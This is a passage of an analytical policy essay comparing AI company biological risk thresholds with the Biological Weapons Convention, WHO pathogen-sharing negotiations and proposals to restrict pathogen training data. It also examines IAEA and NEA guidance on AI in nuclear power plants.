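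At the higher thresholds, OpenAI promises to stop development, while Anthropic promises stronger protections. Anthropic also publishes more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry but does not commit to following them alone, because it thinks a careful company that paused could leave AI development to careless ones. Anthropic must get an outside review of its risk report only when the report is heavily redacted and covers a model that has crossed a separate threshold for automating AI research, so crossing a biological threshold is not enough by itself. However, the trust can ask for a review at any time.

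Companies can also change their thresholds. Anthropic revised its CB-2 threshold in May 2026, saying that the new wording tracked the danger more closely. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, the old version concerned help to "moderately resourced expert-backed teams", and Anthropic called the change a clarification. A model that only speeds up such a team might have met the old test, but the new one requires the model to replace a world-class specialist, which sounds considerably harder.

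An earlier change affects the BWC more directly. In March 2025 Anthropic added a threshold for models that could substantially help "moderately resourced state programs" to develop CBRN weapons, but its current chemical and biological thresholds do not mention states. They refer to individuals, groups and teams, with a budget of millions of dollars as an example of a well-resourced team. OpenAI's "High" threshold addresses attacks by non-state actors. Both companies' safeguards would presumably also hinder a government laboratory, but neither has a biological threshold specifically for state weapons programmes, which are the BWC's main focus.

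Some of these companies' own rules are becoming law. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reports that 12 companies published or updated a safety framework in 2025, and that most such measures remain voluntary, though a few jurisdictions have started to require them. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is the safety document the company must have under a California law on frontier AI, and it also sets out how OpenAI meets the EU code. Neither law makes OpenAI use a particular biological threshold, but a company that has filed its threshold with a regulator will find it harder to drop that threshold quietly.

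Government AI institutes have less formal power than the AI Office. The UK's AI Security Institute tests models by agreement with the companies and has no regulation to enforce. Its influence comes from its expertise, since it has hired specialists from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Under the EU code, a company must explain whether government advice affects its decision to release a model, but it does not have to follow that advice. An institute can therefore tell a company that a model has crossed a biological threshold, but the company still decides whether to release it.

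### What the evidence supports

The best direct evidence on whether AI helps novices with laboratory work is a randomised trial by Hong and colleagues, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (February 2026). Some of the 153 participants could use AI models from mid-2025, while the rest had only the internet. The main measure was whether participants completed a set of core tasks, and 5.2% of the AI group did, compared with 6.6% of the internet group.

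These percentages correspond to about four people in the AI group and five in the other, so two more successes would have put the AI group ahead. A rough calculation from these figures gives a plausible range for AI's true effect on the success rate, from a decrease of about ten percentage points to an increase of seven. The trial therefore cannot rule out that the models doubled the success rate. It does suggest that AI models of that generation did not turn most novices into competent laboratory workers. The result is less informative about the unusually able or persistent people who would be most likely to attempt an attack.

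OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as "High" in biology although it had no definitive evidence that the product could help a novice cause severe harm, according to its 2025 system card, *ChatGPT agent*. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models that year because their tests could not rule out such help. A company may therefore activate its safeguards when it can no longer show that a model is below the threshold, which is a much lower bar than the threshold's wording suggests. That seems reasonable for a risk of this size, but it makes a company's announcement about a threshold weak evidence of what the model can do.

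Claims about 2026 models are stronger. hugobowne's summary of the Claude Mythos Preview system card, in *CB Threat Models*, reports that the model had probably crossed CB-1 and could save even experts substantial time. In June 2026, Anthropic's *System Card: Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* stated that Mythos 5 without its safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors" but had not crossed CB-2. Anthropic had rewritten CB-2 two weeks earlier, so outsiders cannot easily tell whether Mythos 5 would have crossed the old threshold, though the new wording may well be better.

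No comparable trial with 2026 models has appeared, so these claims depend mostly on tests that the companies ran or commissioned. A new trial would not settle every question, because much about the thresholds is undefined. The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* notes that "High" could mean enabling 0.01% of novices or all of them. If a future model raised the completion rate in a trial like Hong's from 6% to 9%, OpenAI could defend rating the model "High" or rating it lower.

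### A ban on purposes and a limit on capabilities

Article I of the BWC prohibits biological agents and toxins of types and in quantities that have no justification for peaceful purposes, along with equipment designed to use them as weapons. Lawyers call this purpose test the general purpose criterion. Under it, a vaccine maker may keep a dangerous pathogen that a weapons maker may not. Article IV requires each state to take the measures needed to prohibit and prevent such weapons on its territory, but lets the state choose the measures.

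Suppose a company's tests show that its general-purpose model would significantly help people with basic scientific training make a known biological weapon. The AI rules apply at once because the model has crossed a threshold, and the company must add safeguards before release, even though nobody has tried to misuse the model.

A company that builds an AI model for peaceful uses does not violate Article I of the Biological Weapons Convention, since software of this kind is neither a biological agent nor equipment designed for hostile use. It is less clear what Article IV, which requires states to prohibit and prevent the development of biological weapons, demands of the company's home government. The government could argue that a criminal law against making these weapons is enough, or it could conclude that preventing them now requires limits on models. The treaty has no body that can decide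 between these interpretations.

The differences become larger once people start using the model:

- **A vaccine researcher** has a legitimate purpose, and Article X encourages states to help her work. The company's filters may still refuse her questions, because they respond to the content of a request and can only guess at the motive. She may have to apply for special access.
- **A lone attacker** has a prohibited purpose, but the BWC can reach him only through national law and the police, who may know nothing about him. A filter that blocks his request could stop him early.
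- **A government weapons laboratory** breaches Article I whether or not the model helps. It would breach it with an old model far below every threshold, or with no AI at all. The AI rules do not address the programme itself, and if the laboratory runs a downloaded model on its own computers, no company can refuse its requests.

The two kinds of rule partly cover each other's weak points. A limit on capabilities can work before anyone reveals a hostile purpose, and a ban on hostile purposes still applies to weapons made without AI. The rules conflict most when a company refuses a researcher's request. The EU code encourages companies to reduce biosecurity risks "without unduly reducing beneficial biomedical capabilities", but the researcher cannot appeal under the BWC. Her government would have to raise the matter as part of the existing dispute over transfers.

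### National implementation or private control

On one view, these rules supply the national implementation that the BWC lacks. BWC members must prevent the development of biological weapons at home, but many have never filed a declaration about their laboratories. The AI Act gives the EU's 27 member states, all of them BWC members, a common law that covers AI as a new route to such weapons. Company safeguards also reach users in the many countries that don't regulate AI, because a company can apply the same filters everywhere. In Gehring and Oberthür's terms, this is behavioural interaction.

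The opposite view is that the rules move decisions about biological risk from nearly 190 states to a few companies and the governments that regulate them. The companies choose the thresholds, run many of the tests and decide who deserves an exemption. OpenAI's *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age* describes a programme, announced in May 2026, that helps "trusted developers" build defences against biological threats. OpenAI's decisions about whom to trust can therefore affect which countries' scientists get the best tools, much as an export licence would.

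The second view is right about who has power over the models, but "move" is a little misleading. BWC members never decided how much biological help an AI model could give, and without the AI rules, companies would have made most of these decisions anyway, with less explanation. The rules have made it harder for private attackers to get help from the leading commercial models than it would be under the BWC alone. This is a real gain in stringency, though nobody yet knows how many attacks it would prevent.

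The first view overstates how much the rules do for the treaty. Article IV places a duty on states, and a policy that a company can quickly rewrite does not fulfil it. The AI Act comes closer because it is binding law, but the information collected under it goes to the AI Office under confidentiality rules, and BWC members have no regular access to it. The code's drafters urged the office to use what it learns more actively in international forums, while respecting trade secrets.

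In February 2026 an official from the AI Office's safety unit spoke at an online briefing for BWC members, which UNIDIR's *Navigating frontier artificial intelligence* (2026) lists as a joint event with the treaty's support unit. Such briefings can help the two institutions share knowledge, but there is no sign yet that this one changed a decision. The EU code could provide a more lasting link, because it obliges companies to take account of relevant risk information from scientific initiatives that the AI Office has endorsed. If BWC members create their scientific mechanism, the AI Office could endorse it, and companies would then have to consider its relevant findings in their risk assessments, without any change to the treaty.

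Models that anyone can download are a problem on either view. Once a company publishes a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), users can run the model without the company's filters and often remove its built-in refusals. Goldsmith, a specialist in corporate AI governance at the University of Technology Sydney, argues that governments have largely neglected the biological risk from such models and that China and the United States both have an interest in managing it together. The EU code also applies to the most capable downloadable models, but a regulator cannot recall copies that people already have. One company releasing a highly capable model this way could undo much of what stricter companies have achieved.

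### The Asilomar process

In April 2026 the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, an American research centre, tried to bring the two communities together at Asilomar in California, where biologists had met in 1975 to agree on voluntary limits for early genetic engineering. According to the centre's *CNS Organizes Iconic Asilomar Conference on AI and WMD* (2026), more than 100 people took part, including staff from AI companies, American national laboratories and several foreign ministries. UNIDIR's director gave the keynote speech.

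Specialists in biological weapons had their own reasons to look beyond the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC). According to the Center for Global Security Research's *Biosecurity 2026* (2026), a workshop report published the same month, the BWC had looked central to strengthening the norm against these weapons only two years earlier, which implies that it no longer did.

In June 2026, Berke, Herzog and colleagues published seven principles in *The Asilomar Principles for Governing AI Applications in Nuclear and Biological Security*. They ask AI developers to assess dangerous capabilities before release and to support stronger oversight as the risks grow. They call AI companies "geopolitical actors" whose legal and financial obligations should reflect the priority of preventing extinction. They want international cooperation on AI to follow frameworks such as the Biological Weapons Convention.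 They also say governments that restrict access to dangerous capabilities should reduce the incentives to seek them.

These principles combine the two approaches fairly well, because they accept capability limits but tie them to the older treaties' aims. But they set no threshold and are not binding. The conference secretariat adopted them based on the discussions, so they do not commit the companies or foreign ministries whose staff attended.

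The organisers' more practical proposal is a permanent forum where developers and outside experts would decide together which capabilities need closer scrutiny or limits. Herzog, Berke and colleagues (2026), in *AI Is Changing Biological and Nuclear Risks; Governance Must Change Accordingly*, argue that companies usually notice a new capability first but need weapons specialists to judge whether it creates a real danger. The forum would address the main weakness of the company thresholds, which is that the firm selling a model also judges whether it is too dangerous to sell. BWC member states could also use it to learn what the companies have found, if they had seats. The organisers have not yet settled who would choose the forum's members, or what would happen if a company rejected its judgement.

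## The WHO pandemic agreement and pathogen data for AI

Company thresholds apply once a model exists, but some biosecurity researchers want to act earlier by restricting the pathogen data used to train biological models. Meanwhile, WHO members are negotiating a system to share much of the same data quickly and widely. If both efforts succeed, a laboratory that sequences a new virus could have a duty to share the sequence and a duty to control who sees it. This is probably the clearest conflict of mandates between AI governance and an older regime, although neither duty is in force yet.

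### What countries would give and get

In May 2025, WHO members adopted the Pandemic Agreement, a treaty on preventing and responding to pandemics. Its Article 12 creates a Pathogen Access and Benefit-Sharing (PABS) system and leaves the details to an annex. Countries would supply samples and genetic sequences of pathogens with pandemic potential. In return, they would get a share of the vaccines, treatments and tests that companies develop from them.

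Article 12 already sets the main benefit. *WHO missed another deadline on its pandemic pathogen deal*, from Rebel News, a Canadian outlet hostile to the agreement, summarises the terms. During a pandemic emergency, the target is for WHO to receive 20% of each participating manufacturer's output of relevant products as they are produced. Manufacturers would donate at least 10% of output, and WHO could buy the rest of its share at affordable prices. A company making 50 million doses a month would donate at least 5 million and reserve roughly another 5 million for WHO to buy. The annex still has to define a participating manufacturer. According to *As Pandemic Talks Resume, EU Diplomat Sharply Criticises ‘Ideological Polarisation’* (Cullinan, 2026), developing countries also want companies to pay a subscription, transfer technology and license their products to other producers.

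By September 2026 negotiators largely agreed on the steps that should follow a discovery. Ramakrishnan (2026), in *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*, a report for the campaign group Third World Network, describes them:

1. A country identifies the pathogen and assesses the risk.
2. It notifies WHO.
3. Designated laboratories and databases make the sample and its sequence available.
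4. Both carry a permanent identifier, so that others can trace where they came from and who has passed them on.

Negotiators have not agreed to make these steps legally binding. Many developed countries want a government to notify WHO within 24 hours of identifying a pathogen. Other governments want to finish a risk assessment first, arguing that a virus found in a remote animal population may pose no immediate danger to people. Some developed countries also want access to pathogens that could cause a smaller international emergency, without owing benefits until there is a pandemic. One developing-country delegate told Third World Network that his side would not accept a duty to share on those terms.

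Governments cannot sign or ratify the Pandemic Agreement until they have adopted the annex. This rule protects countries that expect to supply pathogens, because they will know what they are owed before they commit. It also lets a dispute over one article delay the whole treaty. Americo Zampetti, the EU's chief negotiator, has complained that the annex is holding the "mother agreement" hostage.

### Older rules on access

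The annex has to fit within the Nagoya Protocol of 2010, an agreement under the biodiversity convention. The protocol lets a government require consent and agreed terms before anyone takes genetic material from its territory. Negotiating these case by case is too slow for a laboratory in an epidemic, so the protocol does not apply between parties to a specialised agreement on particular resources, as long as that agreement is consistent with the protocol's aims. Article 12 of the pandemic agreement requires the annex to be consistent with them, which makes it a fairly clear case of nesting. However, governments have long disagreed about whether the protocol covers sequence data or only physical material, and the annex would have to settle that question for pathogens.

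The annex borrows more from WHO's Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework of 2011. WHO members negotiated the framework after Indonesia stopped sending bird flu samples to WHO's laboratories, because companies were using such samples to develop vaccines that Indonesia could not afford. Under the framework, laboratories share influenza viruses that could cause a pandemic, and manufacturers sign contracts with WHO. In its contract, a vaccine maker can, for example, promise to donate 10% of its pandemic vaccine or to reserve 10% at affordable prices. Article 12 uses very similar figures. Think Global Health's *To Finish the Pandemic Agreement, WHO Needs a Trustworthy Viral Database* calls the influenza laboratory network the template for the one in the annex.

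The borrowed model may not work as well for diseases other than influenza. Influenza changes constantly, so vaccine makers keep needing new samples and have a reason to stay on good terms with WHO's network. With a new coronavirus, a company may need only one published sequence to start work, and it may never have to ask WHO for anything.

It is also unclear which system will govern influenza. Ramakrishnan reports that in September negotiators removed a note in the draft annex about possibly excluding influenza viruses, but the definition of the pathogens covered is still unsettled. If both systems cover the same virus, a manufacturer could owe benefits under two contracts or try to choose the less demanding one.

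### Missed deadlines

Negotiators were supposed to finish the annex in time for the May 2026 meeting of the World Health Assembly, WHO's governing body. WHO (2026) announced on 1 May that they needed more time, and on 22 May the Assembly gave them another year. Buder (2026) notes in *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement* that the Assembly explicitly told them to develop legally binding contracts, which leaves less room for voluntary benefits.

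The July session considered two competing proposals. The Africa Group's "federated" model would keep samples and raw data in the country or region that supplied them. Manufacturers would have to accept a data agreement and sign a benefit-sharing contract before getting access. The EU's "hybrid" model would connect existing laboratories and databases under common rules, with several routes of access. Buder notes that the two share much, including a WHO-coordinated laboratory network, permanent identifiers and binding contracts. They differ on whether users must register, whether users can download raw data and when users start to owe benefits.

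Cullinan (2026), in *Developing Countries Unite Over Need For Binding Contracts With Pharma*, reports that almost every regional group that spoke at the opening in September asked for standard contracts. The EU opposes such contracts. It and other industrialised countries argue that full obligations from the earliest stages of research would burden small companies and drive users to other sources.

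The same disagreement opened the November session. Pakistan, speaking for the Eastern Mediterranean region, rejected the argument that manufacturers can get sequences elsewhere anyway, and said that countries share quickly when they "can see what comes back" (Cullinan, 2026, *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks*). The session ended on 13 November without a final text. Members reaffirmed that they want the annex ready for the Assembly in May 2027 (WHO, 2026, *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex*), and Rebel News lists three more formal rounds between January and March.

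### The letter of February 2026

On 10 February 2026 a group of scientists and campaigners wrote to WHO's members about the biosecurity of the proposed system. IT for Change's *Biosecurity Issues in the PABS Negotiations* (2026) gives the full text and lists 24 signatories: five scientific organisations, four academics and 15 civil society groups. Third World Network's *Scientists Warn of Critical Biosecurity Gaps in Pandemic Agreement* (2026) considerably exaggerates by crediting the letter to "more than two dozen scientific organizations and leading researchers". Third World Network signed the letter and has campaigned for binding benefit-sharing throughout the talks.

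The signatories object that the draft annex only refers in general terms to existing laws on biosafety, biosecurity and export controls. It does not explicitly require people who receive samples or sequences to identify themselves or accept enforceable obligations. The signatories think AI and synthetic biology have made this gap more dangerous. Someone with a virus's sequence can have the DNA made and may not need a sample, and AI can design new sequences that get past the checks DNA suppliers run on orders. They ask for text that would:

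- identify all recipients and bind them by contract to minimum biosafety and biosecurity duties
- make researchers report to WHO any work that makes a pathogen more harmful or more likely to cause a pandemic
- make laboratories and databases accountable to WHO members, with open logs of who used what
- oblige users to report accidents, infections and breaches of their computer systems
- track samples and data from one user to the next.

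The signatories offer thin evidence for their claim that a coordinated attack with several pathogens is much more than a theoretical threat. They cite 2022 testimony to the US Senate and a 2023 report on a classroom exercise with chatbots. Their objection to anonymous access does not depend on either source. More surprisingly, they do not mention training AI models in any of their five requests. A company could register, report its accidents, train a model on the sequences and publish the model for anyone to download. Only the contracts could prevent this, and the signatories do not specify what terms on AI the contracts should include.

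The letter also cites WHO guidance, which recognised the general problem before the negotiations began. A 2022 WHO framework on the life sciences warns that people could misuse biological data, and WHO's 2024 laboratory guidance recommends a policy on publishing information from work with dangerous material. WHO's separate guidance on AI in health is mostly about patient care and gives negotiators little help with outbreak data.

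No negotiator seems to have answered the letter publicly. Hindustan Times' *No consensus among WHO member states on pathogen Access and Benefit Sharing* reports that developed countries were still arguing in July for anonymous access to sequences. The September agreement on permanent identifiers comes close to the letter's last request, but it is poor evidence that the letter had any influence, because Article 12 already called for traceability and more than 80 countries had submitted draft contracts in December 2025, two months before the letter.

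### Proposals to restrict what models learn from

*Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) contains the most detailed proposal for graded access. It sorts biological data into five levels by how much each type could help a model design a dangerous pathogen, and access gets harder at each level.

| Level | Examples of data | Proposed access |
|---|---|---|
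| 0 | The vast majority of biological data | Open |
| 1 | Sequences and protein structures of viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms | Managed access, with logs and download limits |
| 2 | Host range, environmental stability or evasion of tests, for virus families that could cause animal pandemics | Verified identity and hardware keys |
| 3 | Transmissibility, virulence, immune evasion or drug resistance, for families likely to infect people | Approval of each use, with work done in a secure research environment |
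| 4 | Variants that are more transmissible, virulent or evasive than known natural forms, from families that could cause human pandemics | Advance screening, with the strictest monitoring |

In a secure research environment, scientists send their code to the data instead of downloading the data, and staff check the results before releasing them. The operator can also stop users from exporting a model trained on the most hazardous data.

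Some experiments support Bloomfield and colleagues' case for restricting data. The developers of ESM3, a protein model, left viral proteins out of its training data, and it did noticeably worse on virus tasks. The developers of Evo 2, a genome model, left out viruses that infect complex organisms, and it predicted poorly how mutations affect human viruses. Some of Bloomfield's co-authors later trained Evo 2 further on sequences from human viruses, and it became better at predicting other human viruses and at spotting variants of the COVID-19 virus that escape immunity. Leaving data out therefore reduces what a model can do, but anyone who has the model and can find the data may be able to restore much of the lost ability.

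This is the main argument for controlling the data as well as the model. Jassi Pannu of Johns Hopkins University says in Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) that legitimate researchers should have access to risky data, but nobody should post it where "no one can track who downloads it". More than 100 researchers have endorsed data controls in principle. The plan from Pannu's group applies only to new data. Yassif, a biosecurity specialist writing for the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), thinks trying to remove pathogen data already online would probably fail and could harm public health systems that use it.

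The conflict with WHO's task is therefore narrower than it first looks. The sequence of a new human virus would normally be at level 1, where most scientists could get it after giving some information about who they are. Most level 3 and 4 data come from later experiments, such as those that measure how mutations affect a virus's ability to enter human cells. A laboratory might use a PABS sample in those experiments, but the annex mainly covers samples and sequences rather than the results of experiments.

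That conclusion depends on an assumption that Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge they have not proved. They expect experimental data to matter more than plain sequences, because a virus's behavior is hard to predict from its genome alone. But some models already predict viral fitness from sequences, and Bloomfield and colleagues cite work by King's team on designing bacteriophages. If larger models can learn enough from sequences, the plan would have to restrict the data that WHO most wants countries to share.

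### The case for open data

The start of the COVID-19 pandemic is the strongest evidence for sharing pathogen data openly. Scientists published the first genome of the virus on 10 January 2020, and Moderna and BioNTech were using it to select vaccine candidates before WHO declared a pandemic in March. The blog post *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026) argues that many laboratory studies from those weeks would have fallen under level 3 or 4.

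Bloomfield and colleagues want governments to lift the restrictions during a significant outbreak. But in January 2020, nobody knew how far the new coronavirus would spread. Without that knowledge, a panel of experts would have had to decide whether the exception applied, and even a short delay could have slowed work on vaccines and tests. A government also cannot recall data once people have copied them, so each outbreak would leave more data about a dangerous human pathogen permanently public.

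Developing countries object to restrictions for a different reason, and they also object to complete openness. African laboratories contributed important genomic data during the pandemic, including early identification of variants. Yet the continent, with about 17% of the world's people, received less than 3% of vaccine supplies, according to Capital FM's *African Groups Warn Open Pathogen Access Route Could Undercut Benefit-Sharing* (2026). A free public database lets a wealthy company use the data and owe nothing in return. A secure facility in a rich country could be worse for the country that supplied the data, if its scientists had to apply for access to data from their own patients.

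AI makes it harder to claim a share of the benefits. A company could train a model on thousands of sequences and use it to design an antibody or vaccine without requesting a sample. It would be very hard to show which country's data the design had depended on. Parties to the biodiversity convention recognised this problem in 2024, when they agreed that large companies profiting from sequence data should pay into a common fund and included AI services on the list of sectors.

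In the WHO talks, benefit-sharing campaigners and biosecurity researchers both want users of pathogen data to be identified, the campaigners so that companies can be made to pay and the researchers so that misuse can be traced. The Nigerian branch of the AIDS Healthcare Foundation makes both arguments in Premium Times' *Health group warns global pandemic deal may stall without pathogen-sharing agreement*. The EU asks AI companies to assess biological misuse under its code of practice, while its health negotiators defend open databases. Different officials handle the two subjects, just as environment and trade ministries wrote conflicting rules on plant genes.

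### Registration, tiers and tracing

Requiring users to register would be the least burdensome way to serve both aims. GISAID, the database that held most of the world's COVID-19 sequences, required users to identify themselves, and scientists still shared millions of genomes through it. But database operators would need to check identities, and researchers whose software downloads sequences anonymously would have to change it. *BioTIER* (2026), a study of when AI models should refuse biological questions, notes that other fields already verify users through their institutions but that nobody does so systematically for AI biosecurity. Such checks could shut out independent scientists and small laboratories in poorer countries, and would achieve little if the same sequences remained available in another database without a login.

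Tiered access would protect the riskiest data better but cost much more. The secure research environments need enough computing power to train large models, and Bloomfield and colleagues want the US Congress to pay for a shared platform. Delays could matter even more than the expense. Committees at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) can take months to decide on requests for human genetic data, so the proposal includes guaranteed deadlines and a right of appeal. NTI's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026) recommends that funders offer cheap computing to developers who control access to their models. A similar offer for data would help laboratories in developing countries, but WHO is unlikely to pay for it because its budget has been reduced.

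The annex could solve one of the problems with tiered access. If a country had to notify WHO of a new pathogen within 24 hours, that notification could automatically suspend the restrictions on data about it, without a panel having to meet. Governments could restore the restrictions for new data if the threat turned out to be minor. This would release some risky data unnecessarily, but that seems a reasonable tradeoff for speed in the first weeks of an outbreak.

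Like a secure research environment, the Africa Group's model keeps raw data where they are and makes users accept terms first. But the group designed it to give countries control and bargaining power, and it would not automatically make the data secure. Every national or regional centre would need trained staff, good computer security and a way to screen results. A government could also use its control of a centre to refuse access for political reasons.

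Tracing works well for samples and files but poorly for AI models. An identifier can show that a company downloaded a sequence, but it is not preserved in a trained model's weights. Watermarks hidden in the data might help, but Bloomfield and colleagues say that keeping them intact when someone edits the sequence is still technically hard.

*WHO PABS Annex Negotiations* (Love, 2026) proposes that governments impose benefit-sharing obligations when a company seeks approval to sell a pandemic product, whatever data it used. The maker of an AI-designed vaccine would then owe the same share as any other vaccine maker. Negotiators could also set access rules according to speed and safety, without having to use them to secure payment. The weakness is that countries supplying pathogens would have to trust the governments of the largest markets to enforce the obligations, after a pandemic in which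 those governments bought most of the vaccine for themselves. Neither of the two models before the negotiators relies on this approach.

The two aims look compatible for ordinary sequences, with a modest burden that comes mainly from registration. They are much harder to reconcile for experimental data early in an outbreak, when the same results may help both vaccine designers and someone who wants to make the virus more dangerous. So far the overlap has neither strengthened nor weakened the sharing of pathogens. WHO members would probably still be arguing about registration and contracts without the AI debate, because the dispute over who benefits is much older.

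### The United States outside WHO

The US, which has many of the leading AI companies and a very large drug industry, has no vote on the annex because its withdrawal from WHO took effect on 22 January 2026. American manufacturers could still sign contracts with WHO, since these bind companies, not governments. But the US government would have no duty under the treaty to encourage them to sign, and a company that didn't could still get many sequences from GenBank, the open database run by the NIH.

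The withdrawal also makes it harder to coordinate the two sets of rules. Bloomfield and colleagues want Congress to create an independent Pathogen Data Board that would classify new data and set controls. If it did, American laboratories might have to restrict a kind of data that WHO members had agreed to share, and the two systems would share no forum for resolving the conflict. Bloomfield and colleagues accept that their plan will work in the long run only if every country with significant biological laboratories adopts similar rules.

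The withdrawal's effect on the negotiations is less certain. It may have made binding contracts easier to agree on, because the United States has traditionally defended its drug companies' interests in such talks. But the EU and other wealthy members have kept resisting the contracts that developing countries want, and the talks have missed their deadline.

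## The International Atomic Energy Agency's work on AI

The IAEA has added AI to its work without seeking a new treaty. Its Statute, approved in 1956, already allows it to exchange technical information, write safety standards and inspect nuclear material, and AI is relevant to all three. This route has been much faster than the negotiations at WHO or among BWC members. But it has mostly produced advice, which the agency gives while also promoting nuclear power to AI companies.

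### Guidance for power plants

The IAEA's main publication on AI so far is *Considerations for Deploying Artificial Intelligence Applications in the Nuclear Power Industry*, a technical report from September 2025 usually cited as NR-T-1.26. An international group of experts wrote it. Member states could comment on a draft but did not have to agree on the text, and the report is not binding.

Most of the uses it describes are still pilots. For example, AI models sort through inspection data and mark possible flaws for a human inspector to check. Some operators of boiling water reactors already use a model that predicts how much moisture the steam will carry out of the reactor. Too much moisture damages the turbines and exposes workers to more radiation, so the predictions help operators plan how to load the fuel.

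The experts recommend a graded approach, in which regulators ask for more evidence and closer oversight where a failure would do more harm. They use a scale from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) that runs from level 0, with no AI, to level 4, where a machine decides without human intervention. An operator could start by running a model alongside normal operations, with staff free to ignore its recommendations, and give it more autonomy as it proves reliable. The experts also warn that a person who accepts every recommendation is not a safeguard. Another danger is data drift, where a plant ages or changes its operations until its sensor readings no longer resemble the model's training data.

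The report's advice on the most dangerous uses of AI is not entirely consistent. It recommends isolating AI from safety-critical systems such as reactor control, but it also discusses the limits and backups that AI would need if it controlled a reactor or shut one down in an emergency. The report includes a chapter on risk assessment but leaves the safety and security of AI applications to a separate publication, which is a large omission for a report on reactors.

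A working group that continues this effort brings together 30 member states and more than 130 experts, according to the IAEA's *Technical Meeting on Artificial Intelligence Use in Nuclear Operations*. Its seven task forces cover subjects such as cybersecurity, training, human factors and the graded approach. The agency scheduled a meeting in Vienna from 30 November to 4 December 2026 to share the group's results and ask governments what they need. The suggested topics included how to classify AI systems by their importance to safety. Regulators will have to settle that question before they can apply a graded approach.

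### Which rules apply inside a reactor

An AI system in a European reactor could fall under IAEA guidance, standards from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), the EU's AI Act and the conditions of the plant's licence. Only the AI Act and the licence are binding in themselves. An ISO standard becomes binding if a law, regulator or contract requires it, and a binding rule overrides any IAEA guidance that it contradicts.

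The IAEA and ISO texts are unlikely to conflict because the IAEA's experts based their description of data governance on a data quality standard that ISO publishes with the International Electrotechnical Commission. They also cite related standards on the data life cycle and the quality of AI systems. They do not list the AI Act among their references.

The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* explains that the AI Act classes AI systems as high-risk if they serve as safety components in supplying electricity. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 55* reproduces the Act's reason, which is that a failure could endanger people's lives and health on a large scale. Suppliers and users of high-risk systems must manage risks, keep records and provide for human oversight.

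Draft EU guidelines suggest which AI systems in critical infrastructure would count as high-risk. According to the summary in McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, a system that looks for anomalies in an electricity grid's critical functions appears to be high-risk. A tool that predicts when a gas pipeline needs maintenance is not, provided that the existing safety systems work independently of it. By the same logic, a model that predicts pump failures in a nuclear plant would probably be exempt from the high-risk duties, while one that could shut down the reactor probably would not. Most of the pilots in the IAEA report look more like the pump model.

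If the AI Act does cover a system, the operator has to satisfy both the Act and the nuclear regulator, so in practice the stricter requirement prevails. The EU makes its nuclear safety law under a separate treaty, Euratom, which the general EU treaties cannot override. That would matter if the two sets of rules contradicted each other, but duplication is more likely because both broadly require good data, human oversight and monitoring. Retraining a model, for example, could require one review under the AI Act and another under the plant's licence. Nuclear operators have some experience with such overlaps because general EU cybersecurity laws also affect their plants. Outi Slant studies this effect in a law bulletin from the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency (OECD NEA, 2026).

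Operators and regulators have time to resolve this. Bayern Innovativ's *EU Postpones AI Regulations for Critical Infrastructure* reports that the duties for high-risk AI in critical infrastructure now start on 2 December 2027.

### The RegLab exercise

Regulators have tried to work out in advance what they would require of an AI system in a nuclear plant. The NEA's International RegLab Project does this through "sandboxing", in which regulators, operators and developers examine a new technology together before anyone applies for permission to use it. According to *International Regulatory Sandbox* (Sefta and Smeatham, 2025), the project runs from March 2025 to September 2027 and follows a British pilot in 2023 and an international pilot. The IAEA's network on innovation in operating plants helped with the international pilot and cooperates with RegLab.

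The first cycle worked as follows:

1. Participants agreed on a problem that AI might solve and turned it into a hypothetical use, in which AI monitors live data from many sensors and looks for behaviour that differs from what operators expect.
2. They set four aims for this system: to detect faults early, to track the plant's changing level of risk, to schedule maintenance according to risk, and to justify running the plant closer to its operating limits.
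3. They wrote a mock case for the system, covering safety, security, safeguards and environmental protection, much as an operator would for a regulator.
4. They examined the case in workshops, looking for obstacles and ways around them.

OECD NEA's *AI in nuclear operations* reports that about 30 people attended the main workshop in Toronto in October 2025. The participating organisations came from Canada, France, Japan, South Korea, Spain, the United Kingdom and the United States.

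The results came out in April 2026. OECD NEA's *International RegLab Project reports on AI use in nuclear power plant operations* lists explainability and data as the two main challenges. Participants wanted AI systems to give reasons that an auditor could check, but concluded that even a well-explained system is not safe enough alone where a mistake could have serious consequences. Such uses also need defence in depth, the nuclear industry's practice of placing several independent barriers between a fault and an accident. Nuclear News' *OECD NEA project gets ahead of AI use in nuclear industry* (2026) gives examples such as checking a model's output against fixed rules or a physics simulation, or using AI only to supplement a conventional analysis. On data, participants suggested independent verification and tight limits that stop a model from operating in conditions it did not encounter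 in training.

The fourth aim, running closer to the limits, shows why they insisted on other barriers. In a 2024 paper that MeriTalk quotes, the American, British and Canadian regulators stated that nobody had a method for calculating how likely an AI component is to fail. Consider a plant with invented numbers:

- With normal margins, a fault activates the protection system once every ten years. The protection fails once in 10,000 times, so an accident occurs about once in 100,000 years.
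- With narrower margins, such faults would occur every year unless the AI caught them first. If the AI misses a share *p* of them, the yearly chance of an accident is *p* × 1/10,000.
- The plant is as safe as before only if *p* is no more than 0.1, meaning that the AI misses at most one fault in ten.

An operator who cannot establish *p* cannot show that the change is safe. If the operator keeps its normal margins and adds the AI only as an extra warning, the accident rate should not rise even if the AI misses every fault. This assumes that the AI does not interfere with the protection system and that staff stay as alert as before. Regulators can therefore accept AI as an addition to existing barriers much sooner than as a reason to relax them.

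RegLab did not test a working AI system, so its findings are the considered views of a small group of experts. They are still useful because operators can learn what a regulator is likely to ask before they spend money on a system. Participants raised a problem that neither operators nor regulators could solve alone. If a regulator can see a plant's live data, people may hold the regulator partly responsible for failing to act on a warning.

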